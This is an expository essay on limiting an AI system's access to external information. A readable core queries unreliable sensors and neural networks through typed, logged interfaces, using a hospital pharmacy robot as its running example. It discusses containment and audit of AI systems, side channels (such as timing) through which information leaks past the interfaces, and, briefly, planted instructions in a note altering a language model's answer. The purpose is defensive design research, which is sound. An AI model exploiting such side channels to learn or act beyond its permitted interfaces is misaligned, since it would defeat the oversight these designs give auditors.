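# Limiting an AI System's Access to External Information: Effects on Transparency, Knowledge and Action

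## What an external source is, and the argument for limiting access to it

Limiting an AI system's access to external information lets outsiders tell what it could have known and done. In this design, a program that people can inspect makes the decisions. It learns about the world only by querying a fixed list of sources, such as sensors and neural networks, and it must not assume that their answers are true. It acts only through a fixed list of commands. Someone who has the program and a complete record of the queries and answers can work out the most the system could have known at any moment, without having watched it run.

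In many AI agents, by contrast, a language model with a web browser and a command line can read almost any page and run almost any program that its host machine permits, and the same network reads the pages and decides what to do. The narrower design has no settled name. Its parts come from formal verification (the mathematical proof that a program meets written requirements), computer security, distributed computing, and research on AI interpretability and alignment.

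### The core, its sources and its actuators

The *core* is the part of the system that its builders write or specify openly, and it determines which information the system requests and which actions it takes. An *external source* is anything outside the core that supplies it with information, such as a sensor, a neural network or a database. An *actuator*, such as a motor or a payment service, carries out the core's commands. Actuators usually report back, and those reports also count as external sources, because a gripper can report that it has closed when it has not.

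Engineers who write formal specifications already separate a system from what is outside it. *World vs Machine*, an essay on specification, defines the machine as the part being designed and the world as everything around it. The machine can read some variables that only the world can change. The engineer has to model the transfer that enters the system, but not why a person writes a cheque. But if the world sends bad data, the specification has to include its arrival.

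A neural network counts as external to the core even when the builders trained it themselves and run it on the robot's own computer, because nobody can read it. Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, writes in *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, on his blog *Structure and Guarantees*, that learned programs are hard to understand because they have little apparent structure. Proof has not helped much so far. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that gives one person's judgement, rates a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to verify neural networks as approximately a negative result, and as the last chance for such work on the timeline that matters. The design does not depend on networks staying unreadable, since a network can move into the core if someone learns to read it.

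A robot that fills prescriptions in a hospital pharmacy might have at its core an ordinary program, short enough for one engineer to review. The program gets information from four external sources.

| Source | Question from the core | Permitted answers | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How heavy is the packet? | A whole number of milligrams from 0 to 65,535 | The calibration drifts |
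| Camera network | Which product does the image show? | One of 1,000 product codes | Two white tablets look alike |
| Gripper | Did the gripper close? | Yes or no | A switch sticks |
| Language model | Which product does the next note order, and how many? | A product code, a count from 0 to 255, and a yes-or-no flag for a pharmacist | The model misreads an abbreviation |

For each order, the core queries the language model about the next prescription note, sends the gripper to the right bin, and checks that the gripper closed. It then queries the camera network and the scale about the packet. If the product codes match and the weight fits the count, the core commands the gripper to release the packet into the patient's tray. Otherwise it calls a pharmacist. The fixed answer forms and the fixed list of commands make up a *typed interface*. The language model cannot pass the core a sentence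 because the core has no slot for one, and the text of the note never reaches the core. The *transcript* is the ordered record of every query and answer.

### Four meanings of "oracle"

An *oracle* is an external source whose inner workings the designer ignores, considering only the questions put to it and the answers it gives. The word has at least four older technical meanings, which are easy to confuse.

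Alan Turing introduced the oldest of these sources, the oracle, in 1939. He imagined a computing machine that could consult an oracle and get the answer, in a single step, to a question that no ordinary machine can settle. The usual textbook example is whether a given program will ever stop. Turing did not say how the oracle worked. Its answers are assumed to be always right, and the theory is about what else a machine could compute with them.

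*The Oracle Is the Deliverable*, an essay on programming with AI agents, defines an oracle in software testing as any mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. The newsletter *Do you know how it should work?* quotes the computer scientist John Regehr, who says that the simplest oracle a computer can run is a test case, and that even a large number of test cases is weak.

Blockchain developers call a service that brings in outside facts an oracle. A program stored on a blockchain can see only what the chain records, so a contract that pays out on the price of wheat has to get the price from somewhere else. If that price is wrong, the contract will pay the wrong person even if its code has no bugs. Finkbeiner and Almashaqbeh (2025) survey many academic and industrial oracle designs, which differ in their security assumptions.

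Alignment researchers use "Oracle AI" for an AI that its builders confine to answering questions, in the hope that it will be safer than one that acts. *Question-answering AI* is a clearer name. People ask this kind of AI questions, whereas in the pharmacy example the core of the system asks the questions.

An oracle here is a closed box, as it was for Turing, but it can be wrong. An *unreliable oracle* is one whose answers the core may not assume to be true, though it may rely on any stated limit on their error. In practice, this is closest to the blockchain developers' problem. It is far from the testers' meaning, because a test oracle judges a program's output, while the pharmacy scale supplies input.

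### Two kinds of transparency

People who ask for transparency in AI may want to know where a system's information came from or how one of its components computes. Limiting the system's access to external sources helps them trace the information but does almost nothing to help them understand the components.

Suppose the robot gives 10 mg tablets to a patient whose doctor ordered 5 mg. The transcript shows that the language model correctly returned the code for the 5 mg product, but the camera network wrongly returned the same code for the packet in the gripper. A technician can then tell that the camera network failed and recall every other packet approved because the network returned that code. The transcript does not show why the network misidentified the packet.

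Interpretability research tries to supply that missing explanation, usually by giving people a partial understanding of a network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a more ambitious aim, a full explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate how the network will behave. It also notes that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. If fully understanding a component requires an explanation like that, recording the component's answers seems easy by comparison, though the record captures much less.

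In ordinary software too, knowing where code came from does not establish what it does. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a library comes from its stated publisher. As Chlipala points out in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, the publisher may still be malicious, an attacker may have compromised the publisher, or an honest programmer may have made a mistake. He cites the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in narrow circumstances involving bitcoin. The package would have passed a check of its origin. His remedy is to ship code with a proof of what it does, which a computer can check without trusting the sender. Nobody can yet attach such a proof to the camera network's claim that a tablet is 5 mg.

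### The argument

The case for the design rests on five premises.

1. The properties that people require of the system hold even when answers are wrong.
2. Every effect that the system has on the world passes through a listed interface.
3. People can read the core.
4. The core has no source of information that is missing from the list.
5. People know what the core and its components knew at the start.

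The conclusion is that the core and the transcript together bound what the system could have learnt and done.

The reasoning from premises to conclusion is short. Write *s*₀ for the core's starting state and *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ for the answers it receives, and suppose that the core is deterministic, so that the same state and the same input always produce the same next step. Its first question depends on *s*₀ alone. Its second depends on *s*₀ and *a*₁, its third on *s*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and so on. After *n* answers its state is therefore

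*s*ₙ = *F*(*s*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ),

where *F* is a function that anyone can work out from the core's code. Each command is likewise a function of the starting state and the answers so far.

If two situations in the pharmacy would have produced the same answers, the core ends in the same state in both, so it cannot have learnt which one it was in. An auditor with the code and the transcript can replay the run and recover every command. Before the robot has run, the auditor can also go through every sequence of answers that the typed interface permits and check which commands could ever follow. The equation does not hold if the core uses random numbers or consults a clock, unless the transcript logs those values as answers too.

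Premise 3 supplies *F*, premise 5 supplies *s*₀, and premise 4 guarantees that the list of answers is complete. Premise 2 lets the auditor treat the commands as everything the system did. Premise 1 serves a different purpose, because a replay works as well on false answers as on true ones. Without premise 1, a bad reading could lead the robot to poison someone, even if an auditor could later reconstruct exactly how it happened.

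Whether premise 1 can hold depends on how people phrase the requirement. A proof can establish that "the robot releases a packet only if the camera network and the language model gave the same product code" whatever answers they give, because this requirement concerns only answers and commands, whereas "the patient gets the right drug" concerns the pills themselves. Chlipala makes a related point about sensor tampering in *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*: either the sensor did not matter to the specification, or distorting its values can easily break the specification. He means this as reassurance, since a finished proof then excludes such tampering inside whatever the proof covers. But if a guarantee survives arbitrary answers from a source outside the proof, such as the camera network, it cannot depend on that source naming pills correctly. So the premise fails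 for the requirement that patients care about most, unless something limits how often or how badly the answers go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers a similar complaint about a research programme that would pair AI systems with a mathematical model of the world and a proof. It argues that the model need not remove uncertainty so long as it handles uncertainty soundly. That seems right, but somebody still has to supply the limits on error, and those limits may also be wrong.

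Premise 2 can fail where a command turns into a physical event. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes one of Chlipala's own projects, an Internet-connected lightbulb controller with a single proof that covers all of its digital parts, including the processor. In *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, he grants that the proof assumes a working actuator, and that if the actuator starts a house fire, the owner is in trouble regardless of the proof. The pharmacy gripper could also crush a tablet while obeying a permitted command. Asking the language model a question can have effects too. If the model runs on another company's servers, asking it about the next note sends a patient's prescription to those servers, so the list of interfaces has to include the questions. Even a complete list doesn't make the items on it harmless. Chlipala imagines a shopping agent with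 a bug that repeats its last order over and over, and each of those orders would go through the proper channel.

A person could read the core, as premise 3 requires, without going through it line by line. Chlipala would accept automated factory software that humans can't understand, provided that a proof ties it to a specification they can. Either way, the premise may be true but not useful. If the core only queries a language model for the next action and carries it out, a person can read it in five minutes and learn almost nothing about how the system will behave. The more of the decision the builders leave to external sources, the less people can learn about the system's behavior from reading the core.

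Premise 4 fails whenever information arrives by a path that nobody designed to carry it, which security researchers call a *side channel*. In his post on proof-carrying code, Chlipala warns that real systems may not respect the clean boundaries in their architecture diagrams, and he gives timing and electromagnetic emissions as examples. He is concerned with secrets leaking out of a system, but information can also leak in. The pharmacy core, for example, needs a clock to control the gripper. If the language model takes longer to process messy notes, the core can measure the delay and infer something about the note that no permitted answer contains. Logging the clock fixes this case, but only if someone has noticed the problem.

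The remaining issue is the knowledge a system has before its first question. A core can infer more from a product code, including a diagnosis, if it holds a table of drugs and the diseases they treat. Premise 5 covers the components as well as the core, and builders cannot inspect a language model's training the way they can inspect such a table. Chlipala's *Intelligence Depends on Organizing* attributes the successes of deep learning to its ability to look up and combine earlier solutions from vast training sets, and his *Codesign for Legibility to AI and Everyone Else* gives the size of the latest foundation models as terabits of weights. In the pharmacy, one answer from each source comes to about 46 bits per order: 16 from the scale, 10 from the camera network, 1 from the gripper and 19 from the language model. A thousand orders a day make 46,000 bits, and a single terabit is roughly twenty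 million times as much. The number of bits in the weights does not measure how much knowledge they hold, and that knowledge can reach the core only 19 bits at a time. Still, the choice of those 19 bits may depend on anything in the training data, and if the model keeps a memory between questions, even a perfect inventory of its starting knowledge goes out of date.

### The nearest earlier statement

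The published work closest to the whole argument is probably Chlipala's *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, a post in his 2026 series. He proposes walling off regions of the economy in which only AI systems make decisions, with a carefully specified interface to everything outside. His main example is a factory whose specification covers both the goods it must deliver and the harms it must avoid, such as toxic emissions. Inside the walls, the machines need no natural language and perhaps no vision. In an introduction added to the LessWrong repost, he writes that alignment problems then concentrate in the interfaces, so designers do not have to confront them in every layer of the system.

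Chlipala's idea closely resembles premises 2 and 4, but its purpose is nearly the reverse. He calls it a mirror image of keeping an AI in a box. His walls protect the AI from the complexity of human life so that its reasoning takes less computation and is more reliable. He does not aim to limit what the AI can find out. The post includes no transcript. It also does not treat neural networks as fallible sources for a readable core to consult, because Chlipala would rather simplify the AI's surroundings until it mostly doesn't need neural networks.

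He acknowledges that an end-to-end proof of a layered system removes the need to trust the specifications in the middle, but people still have to trust the ones at the top and bottom. He also writes that the computing stacks researchers have verified so far assume perfect knowledge of whatever lies beneath them, while AI agents in the real world will have to cope with uncertainty and even hostile platforms. A pharmacy robot faces a mild form of this problem whenever its scale drifts.

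## How a system can use sources that may be wrong

Premise 1 can hold for the pharmacy's release rule, which forbids releasing a packet after a mismatch, but it holds for "the patient gets the right drug" only if something limits the sources' errors. A designer who assumes more about the sources can prove more, but the extra assumptions may be false.

### Programs that ask questions

A program with oracle queries either returns a value and stops, or sends a query and continues in a way that depends on the answer. The program forms a tree, with a branching point for each query and a branch for each permitted answer. Each run follows one path through the tree.

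*Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski et al., 2019) builds this definition into a library for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper adds silent steps, which represent internal work invisible from outside, so that a tree can also describe a program that runs forever without making a request. Two programs count as equivalent if they have the same visible exchanges and differ only by finitely many silent steps. This is useful to an auditor because equivalent cores that receive the same answers leave the same transcript.

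The designer can choose where the program ends and its environment begins. *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (2026) treats even a program's own memory as part of the environment, so storing a value becomes a visible event. A pharmacy engineer worried about faulty memory chips could do the same.

The tree leaves the answering of questions to a separate piece of code, the *handler*, which might, for example, read the scale. To add logging, an engineer wraps the handler in a second one that passes on each question, records the question and its answer, and returns the answer to the core. The core's code does not change. *VCVio* (Tuma, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique in a library for verifying cryptography, which rewinds a program to an earlier point by replaying its transcript.

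A wrapper for the pharmacy should record each question before sending it. VCVio's logging code adds an entry only after the handler returns, so a query that fails leaves no entry. If the pharmacy's wrapper did the same, the core could send a prescription to a language model on another company's servers, the connection could then drop, and the transcript would contain no record that the patient's data had left the pharmacy.

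Verified zkEVM, a project on machine-checked cryptographic protocols, also describes a caching wrapper, which stores each answer and reuses it when the same question is repeated. Applied to the pharmacy scale, it would report the first packet's weight for every packet. The handlers are therefore part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

Designers can choose among four models of how answers go wrong.

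| Model | What the designer assumes | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained answers | Each answer has the declared type, and nothing more | A rule that holds on every branch of the tree |
| Limited number of faults | At most *f* of *n* sources are faulty | A range that contains the true value |
| Stated error probability | Each answer is wrong with at most a known probability | An upper limit on the chance of a bad outcome |
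| Measured advice | People can compare the advice with the truth afterwards | A limit on cost that tightens as the advice improves |

Approaches lower in the table generally require the designer to know more about the source or the task. Measured advice is an odd case because it assumes nothing about how good the advice is, but it does require a way to compare the system's performance with the best possible performance, which many tasks don't allow.

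### Unconstrained answers

If an answer can be any value of the declared type, a proof has to cover every branch of the tree. Such an answer is called "havoc" in verification tools. *Interaction Trees* gives a small program that repeatedly asks for a number and stops when it receives a 9. If the program stops, its last answer was 9, whatever the earlier answers were. Nobody can prove that it stops, because on one branch the program never receives a 9.

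The same limit applies to larger systems. Unconstrained answers are good for showing that a program never does something forbidden, so theorems about containing a system's actions rely on them, but they rarely show that the program does anything useful. For example, a pharmacy robot that calls a pharmacist for every order satisfies the release rule without doing anything useful itself.

A program can do better when it can check the answers. *Oracular Programming* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) proposes a way to write software based on this idea. The programmer writes a *strategy*, a program that leaves its hard decisions open. A language model makes these decisions when the program runs, and ordinary code checks the results. A separate *policy* sets how many suggestions to request, when to go back and try another, and how much to spend. The programmer also gives the model worked examples, with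 tests that show when a change to the strategy has made an example obsolete.

Laurent's thesis *Oracular Programming* (2026) gives a toy example in which a program must find a whole number *n* such that *x*² − 2*x* + *n* is never negative. A language model guesses *n*, then guesses a way to rewrite the expression that makes the result obvious. An algebra package checks that the two forms are equal and that the second cannot be negative. The guess *n* = 1 passes because the expression equals (*x* − 1)². With *n* = 0, the expression is −1 at *x* = 1, so no correct rewriting can pass. The example's policy allows two proof attempts per guess and spends at most a hundredth of a cent in total.

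If the algebra package works, any number that the program returns is right, however bad the model is. A bad model uses up the budget and returns nothing. Laurent and Platzer's larger example, which writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, also estimates how likely the program is to be correct before attempting the proof. That estimate only guides the search, so an overconfident model can waste money but cannot make the proof checker accept a wrong program. Where somebody can write a checker, using one is probably the best answer to unreliable sources, but nobody can write one for the camera network's answers.

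Synthesis modulo oracles also starts with no constraints on the answers, but it then treats each answer it receives as true. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification. In *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021) handle specifications that mention a component which a computer can run but not analyse. Their solver at first assumes that the component could be any function. It proposes a solution, runs the real component to check it, and records each answer as a new assumption. It accepts a solution only when the specification holds for every function consistent with the answers so far.

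One example of this method is finding three prime numbers whose product is 76, using an external program to test for primes. The solver might first propose 1 × 4 × 19. The external program rejects 4, the solver adds the fact that 4 is not prime, and the search eventually reaches 2 × 2 × 19. The prototype takes less than a second. CVC4, an established solver, had to reason from a definition of "prime" and did not solve the problem.

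The method suits an external program that is deterministic and correct. Polgreen and colleagues' main algorithm requires a component that always gives the same answer to the same question, because contradictory assumptions would let the solver derive any conclusion. A scale that reads 12.0 grams and then 12.1 for the same packet does not meet this requirement. A neural network that reads camera images and has fixed weights does, but if it gives the wrong product code, the solver records the mistake as a fact.

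A proof can also make its reliance on an outside tool explicit. TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Lyapunov.Oracle*, part of a library for proofs about neural networks, relies on an external checker for numerical bounds that the proof assistant does not verify. A single axiom states that the bounds hold whenever the checker has approved them, so a reader can see which claim depends on the checker.

### Failure detectors

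In distributed computing, a system can work with an oracle that is often wrong. In the *consensus* problem, several computers have to agree on one value, although some of them may crash. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a computer that has received no messages from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg give each computer an oracle that lists the computers suspected of having crashed. The list can be wrong and can change. In most real systems, according to Harvard's *Failure detectors* lecture notes, the oracle lists a computer when it has not been heard from for too long.

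Chandra and Toueg describe detectors by their completeness (whether they catch real crashes) and their accuracy (whether they leave working computers alone). Quite weak versions of both are enough: every working computer must eventually suspect every crashed one permanently, and there must be at least one working computer that nobody suspects after some point. The detectors may make infinitely many other mistakes.

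Their algorithm for this case runs in rounds and needs more than half of the computers to keep working. In each round, one computer acts as coordinator. It collects the current preferences of a majority, picks the most recently updated one, and proposes it. The other computers wait for the proposal and adopt it if it arrives, but they move on if their detector lists the coordinator as a suspect first. Once a majority has adopted the proposal, the coordinator announces it as the decision.

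Any two majorities have at least one member in common, so a later coordinator always receives any value that an earlier majority adopted. This keeps the computers from deciding on different values even when the detectors are wrong, although a false suspicion wastes a round. The detectors have to be partly right only for the proof that the computers eventually decide.

Chandra et al. consider a related task in which all computers must deliver the same messages in the same order. Even if every detector permanently suspects a working computer, the algorithm must still deliver the same messages to that computer, in the same order, as to the others.

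Designers of other systems can split their requirements in the same way. They can prove that forbidden events never happen, whatever the sources answer, and make assumptions about the sources only to prove that the system makes progress. In the pharmacy, a bad camera could then delay an order but never cause a wrong release. The split does not work, however, for the requirement that the drug be the right one, because that depends on the camera network being correct.

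### At most *f* of *n* sources faulty

A pharmacy with several scales can find a range guaranteed to contain the actual weight, if not too many of the scales are faulty. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most *f* of the *n* scales are faulty, the combined range runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals.

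Suppose three scales weigh the same packet, each accurate to 0.2 grams, and at most one is faulty.

- Scale A gives [11.8, 12.2].
- Scale B gives [12.0, 12.4].
- Scale C gives [14.0, 14.4].

With *n* = 3 and *f* = 1, the method finds the values that lie in at least two intervals. Values from 11.8 to just below 12.0 lie in only one. B begins at 12.0 and A ends at 12.2, so the values from 12.0 to 12.2 lie in both. No value above 12.2 lies in more than one interval, so the result is [12.0, 12.2].

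At least *n* − *f* scales are correct, and each of their intervals contains the true weight. So the true weight lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals, and the combined range must include it. In this example, the combined range is half as wide as any single scale's interval, and C must be faulty because its interval does not touch that range.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked this argument with the proof assistant PVS. His proof assumes that every correct sensor's interval contains the true value and that no more than *f* sensors are faulty. PVS cannot check whether either assumption holds for real scales. If the packet actually weighs 14.2 grams and A and B are both wrong, the method returns [12.0, 12.2] and identifies the only working scale as faulty.

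Marzullo also shows that a specification may have to change when readings are ranges rather than single values. For example, a relief valve on a chemical vessel must open exactly when the pressure exceeds a maximum. If the measured range straddles the maximum, this rule doesn't determine whether the valve should open. To avoid an explosion, the valve should open if any value in the range is too high, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. By contrast, if a catalyst may enter the vessel only above a minimum pressure, it should be let in only when every value in the range is above that minimum.

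The pharmacy release rule works like the catalyst rule. If the order is for 24 half-gram tablets and the core accepts weights from 11.8 to 12.2 grams, a packet whose possible weight ranges from 12.0 to 12.2 grams passes because the whole range is acceptable. If the range of possible weights were wider, more packets would go to the pharmacist.

Rushby points out that a tiny change in one reading can abruptly change the result of Marzullo's method. If C drifts down to [12.41, 12.81], the answer is still [12.0, 12.2]. At [12.40, 12.80], C touches B, so the value 12.4 lies in two intervals and the answer jumps to [12.0, 12.4]. In a control system, such a jump could jolt the actuators. Rushby recommends an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end and the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end. For the three scales, it gives a steadier result, [12.0, 12.4] both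 before and after the drift. But this range does not fit the release rule, so the robot would call a pharmacist about a packet that it would release under Marzullo's method.

The number of scales needed depends on how they fail. If every failure is detected, one working scale out of *n* is enough. An undetected failure can do more damage, for instance when a scale returns a uselessly wide interval. If C gives [0, 65], then every value from 11.8 to 12.4 lies in at least two intervals, and the result is wider than either correct reading. Marzullo shows that the result is guaranteed to be no wider than some correct reading only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty. So the pharmacy would need four scales to tolerate one such fault.

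### Error probabilities and shared mistakes

A camera network returns a product code, which can't usefully be expressed as an interval, so its builders are more likely to state an error rate. If the network misreads at most 1% of packets, the pharmacy should expect up to ten misreadings over 1,000 packets a day. A designer can also calculate an upper limit on the chance of at least one error in a series of queries by adding the individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. For ten packets, that limit is 10%.

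To get a better guarantee, the pharmacy could let three networks vote. If each errs on 1% of packets and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. That makes voting look like a cheap way to turn mediocre networks into an excellent one.

This calculation is unreliable if the networks were trained on the same data. If the training photographs carry the wrong label for one product, all three networks can learn the wrong label. Suppose that 0.5% of packets fool all three networks, and that each network also makes independent errors that bring its total error rate to 1%. The chance that the vote fails is then about 0.51%, roughly 17 times the figure for fully independent errors. Adding more networks of the same kind could never bring it below 0.5%.

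The builders can test for this by running the networks on labelled photographs and counting joint errors. If two networks each fail on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 1 image in 10,000. If both fail on 50 in 10,000, the errors are not independent. But if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, they may contain the same wrong labels, and the networks' shared mistakes will then count as correct answers.

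Marzullo's method has the same problem, though it is less visible. His construction calls for sensors that fail independently. The proof needs only that at most *f* sensors fail, but independence is a reason to believe that limit will hold. Three scales from one factory, calibrated against the same faulty weight, could all be wrong together. Marzullo notes that a program can compute temperature from a pressure gauge's reading, which suggests a better kind of redundancy, since a thermometer and a pressure gauge have fewer ways to fail together. The pharmacy already does something similar when it checks the camera network's answer against the packet's weight, but this doesn't help when the 5 mg and 10 mg tablets weigh the same.

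### Advice whose error people measure afterwards

Researchers who study *algorithms with predictions* ask how much a program can gain from good advice without losing too much to bad advice. In their standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but does not know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least 100 days, and otherwise rent throughout.

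Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This never costs more than twice the best possible amount, and no deterministic rule has a better worst case. If the skier always follows the forecast, the loss has no limit. For example, a skier who trusts a forecast of 10 days rents for the whole season, and if the season lasts 1,000 days, pays 1,000 instead of 100.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, first presented in 2018, use a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least 100 days, the skier buys at the start of day 100λ. If it is shorter, the skier waits until the start of day 100/λ to buy. They prove that the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong the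 forecast is.

For λ = 1/2, the two limits are 1.5 and 3. The skier buys on day 50 after a forecast of a long season and on day 200 after a forecast of a short one.

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 150 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 days | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 days | 200 days | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

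Compared with ignoring the forecast, the skier lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5 when the forecast is correct but raises it from 2 to 3 in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues also prove an intermediate limit of (1 + λ) + η/((1 − λ)·OPT), where η is the forecast's error in days and OPT is the best possible cost. At the end of the season, anyone can calculate η and see which limit applied.

Wei and Zhang (2020) show in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule can avoid the trade-off when buying is expensive. Their argument compares two seasons that begin with the same long forecast and that the skier cannot tell apart at the time of purchase. To do well if the forecast is right, the skier must buy early, by about day 100λ. If the season instead ends on the day of purchase, the skis save almost nothing, and the ratio is near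 1 + 1/λ.

Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average. With λ = 1/2 and a price of 100, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule lowers the limits on expected cost to about 1.27 and 2.61. Wei and Zhang show that a trade-off still remains. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) finds another trade-off when forecasts give a probability for each season length.

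A skier who knows something about the forecaster's record can use it to help set λ. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites work by Benomar and Perchet, who assume a known probability that the forecast falls on the correct side of the purchase price and derive the λ with the lowest expected cost.

These guarantees suit decisions about money or time, such as whether a hospital should rent or buy a second robot, but they don't help much with the choice of tablet. An assurance that the harm will be at most three times the minimum means little when the minimum is zero. Once the patient has swallowed the wrong drug, there is also no way to delay the commitment, as a hospital can by renting the robot for one more day.

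### Sensors, networks and actuators

The models fit physical sensors better than other sources, because engineers can often state how far a working sensor may be off. Rushby describes sensors that check themselves and return a wider interval when they detect a problem. A sensor can also widen its interval as a reading ages, which matters in the pharmacy if someone might touch the packet after the robot weighs it.

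Tampering is harder to handle than noise because an attacker can choose the most damaging error. Marzullo's proof covers this case, since it places no limit on what the faulty sensors report. An attacker who controls scale C still cannot make the result exclude the true weight, but can set C to [12.4, 12.8], which doubles the width of the range and makes the robot call a pharmacist for every packet. An attacker who controls the cable that all three scales share can falsify all three readings, which is more faults than the proof allows. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* addresses how to tell an attack from an ordinary temporary fault, which affects whether the operators should wait for a sensor to recover or disconnect it.

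The main difficulty with neural networks is that an error rate describes only the inputs on which it was measured. Wei and Zhang remark that modern models can be embarrassingly inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. If a manufacturer changes a tablet from white to blue, the old 1% figure does not measure the error rate on the blue tablets. The typed interface can make this worse. The camera network must return one of 1,000 product codes, so any answer it gives for a product outside the list is wrong. Adding a code for "none of these" would let the network report the problem, though it might not use the code. Language models are also vulnerable to instructions planted in a note, which can change the answer.

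The core has no more reason to believe the network's confidence score than its answer, because the same network produces both. A core that rejects low-confidence answers may therefore still accept wrong ones. For example, a network that has never seen a blue tablet may still report 99% confidence. The pharmacy can check old scores against later corrections to find out how often "99%" was right, but this again covers only the kinds of packets it has already handled. The core can safely use the score to decide which packets a pharmacist should examine first, but if a high score lets a packet skip a check, the guarantee depends on the score.

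A command to an actuator may not have its intended effect. A proof about the core can show that it sent "close" to the gripper, and the gripper can report that it closed, yet the packet may have slipped out. A separate source, such as a scale under the bin, gives better evidence than the gripper's own report. If the weight does not drop after the gripper should have lifted a packet, something has gone wrong.

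A missing report is harder to handle than a false one. Suppose the core commands the gripper to release a packet and gets no reply. The gripper may have failed before releasing the packet, or it may have released the packet and then lost its connection. Trying again with another packet could give the patient a double dose, while doing nothing could leave the patient without any. A longer timeout does not show which happened, for the same reason that a failure detector cannot reliably distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. The core can weigh the patient's tray before trying again, and call a pharmacist if the scale does not respond either.

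## Limiting what a system can know

When the gripper stops responding after a release command, the pharmacy core does not know whether the packet fell into the patient's tray. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, defines this use of "know" exactly. An auditor can use the definition to work out the most a core could have learnt from its sources.

### A definition of knowledge

Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* uses a definition of knowledge from Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995). An agent's *local state* is all the information it has access to at a given moment. The agent knows a fact if that fact is true in every possible situation where the agent would have the same local state.

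The pharmacy core's starting state and transcript determine its local state. For an actual situation *w*, let *K*(*w*) be the set of all situations that would have given the core the same starting state and transcript. The core knows a fact in *w* exactly when the fact is true in every situation in *K*(*w*).

Suppose a packet holds either 12 or 24 tablets, of either 5 mg or 10 mg, and tablets of both strengths weigh the same. That makes four possible situations. If the camera network is accurate and returns the code for 5 mg, two situations remain, one with 12 tablets and one with 24, so the core knows the strength but not the count.

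This definition may credit the core with more than it has worked out. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* counts a processor as knowing everything that follows from its observations, whether or not it does the reasoning, but also allows stricter definitions, such as counting only the facts that a processor has stored explicitly. The core may also forget, since *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* notes that a local state need not preserve earlier ones. An auditor who works from the full transcript may therefore overestimate what the core knew, which is safer than underestimating it.

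The result also depends on which situations the designer counts as possible. If the camera network could return any code for any packet, its answer is compatible with all four situations, and the core has learnt nothing about the packet. A designer proving that the release rule is safe should make that assumption, because it is the worst case for safety. But an auditor who wants to set an upper limit on what the core could have learnt should assume that the camera network is accurate, because ruling out errors leaves fewer possible situations, and the core then knows more.

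A core that is 99% sure of a diagnosis does not know it in this sense. Halpern and O'Neill warn that definitions of secrecy based only on what an agent can rule out are too weak for this reason, and they add versions based on probability.

### Removing a source

With two sources, the core can rule out a situation if either answer conflicts with it. The remaining situations are those compatible with both answers:

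*K*(camera and scale) = *K*(camera) ∩ *K*(scale).

If the scale shows that the packet holds 24 tablets, only one of the four situations remains. Without the scale, the system also cannot rule out the situation in which the packet holds 12 tablets of 5 mg. Any fact about the packet that is true in both situations is also true in the first, so removing the scale's reading can reduce what the system knows about the packet but cannot increase it.

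Removing a source cannot raise the most that a core could learn under any plan of questions, because a core that has the source can already follow every plan that doesn't use it. Removal may still change what the core asks. Without a scale, for example, it might ask the camera network a question it would otherwise never have asked, and learn a fact that way.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* uses the same intersection to define what a group of processors knows collectively. A hospital that gives the camera to one core and the scale to another does very little to limit what the system can know if the cores can exchange messages.

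Halpern and O'Neill's strongest requirement, *total secrecy*, is that an observer can never rule out any state of the party it observes. They consider this too strong for almost any imaginable system. An observer with a clock, for example, can rule out every state that occurs only at other times. They therefore also let the designer choose which part of the state to protect. A robot that fills prescriptions can't meet a requirement that its core learn nothing about the patient, but the designer could require that the core not learn the patient's record number, and that could be tested.

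### Counting the possible transcripts

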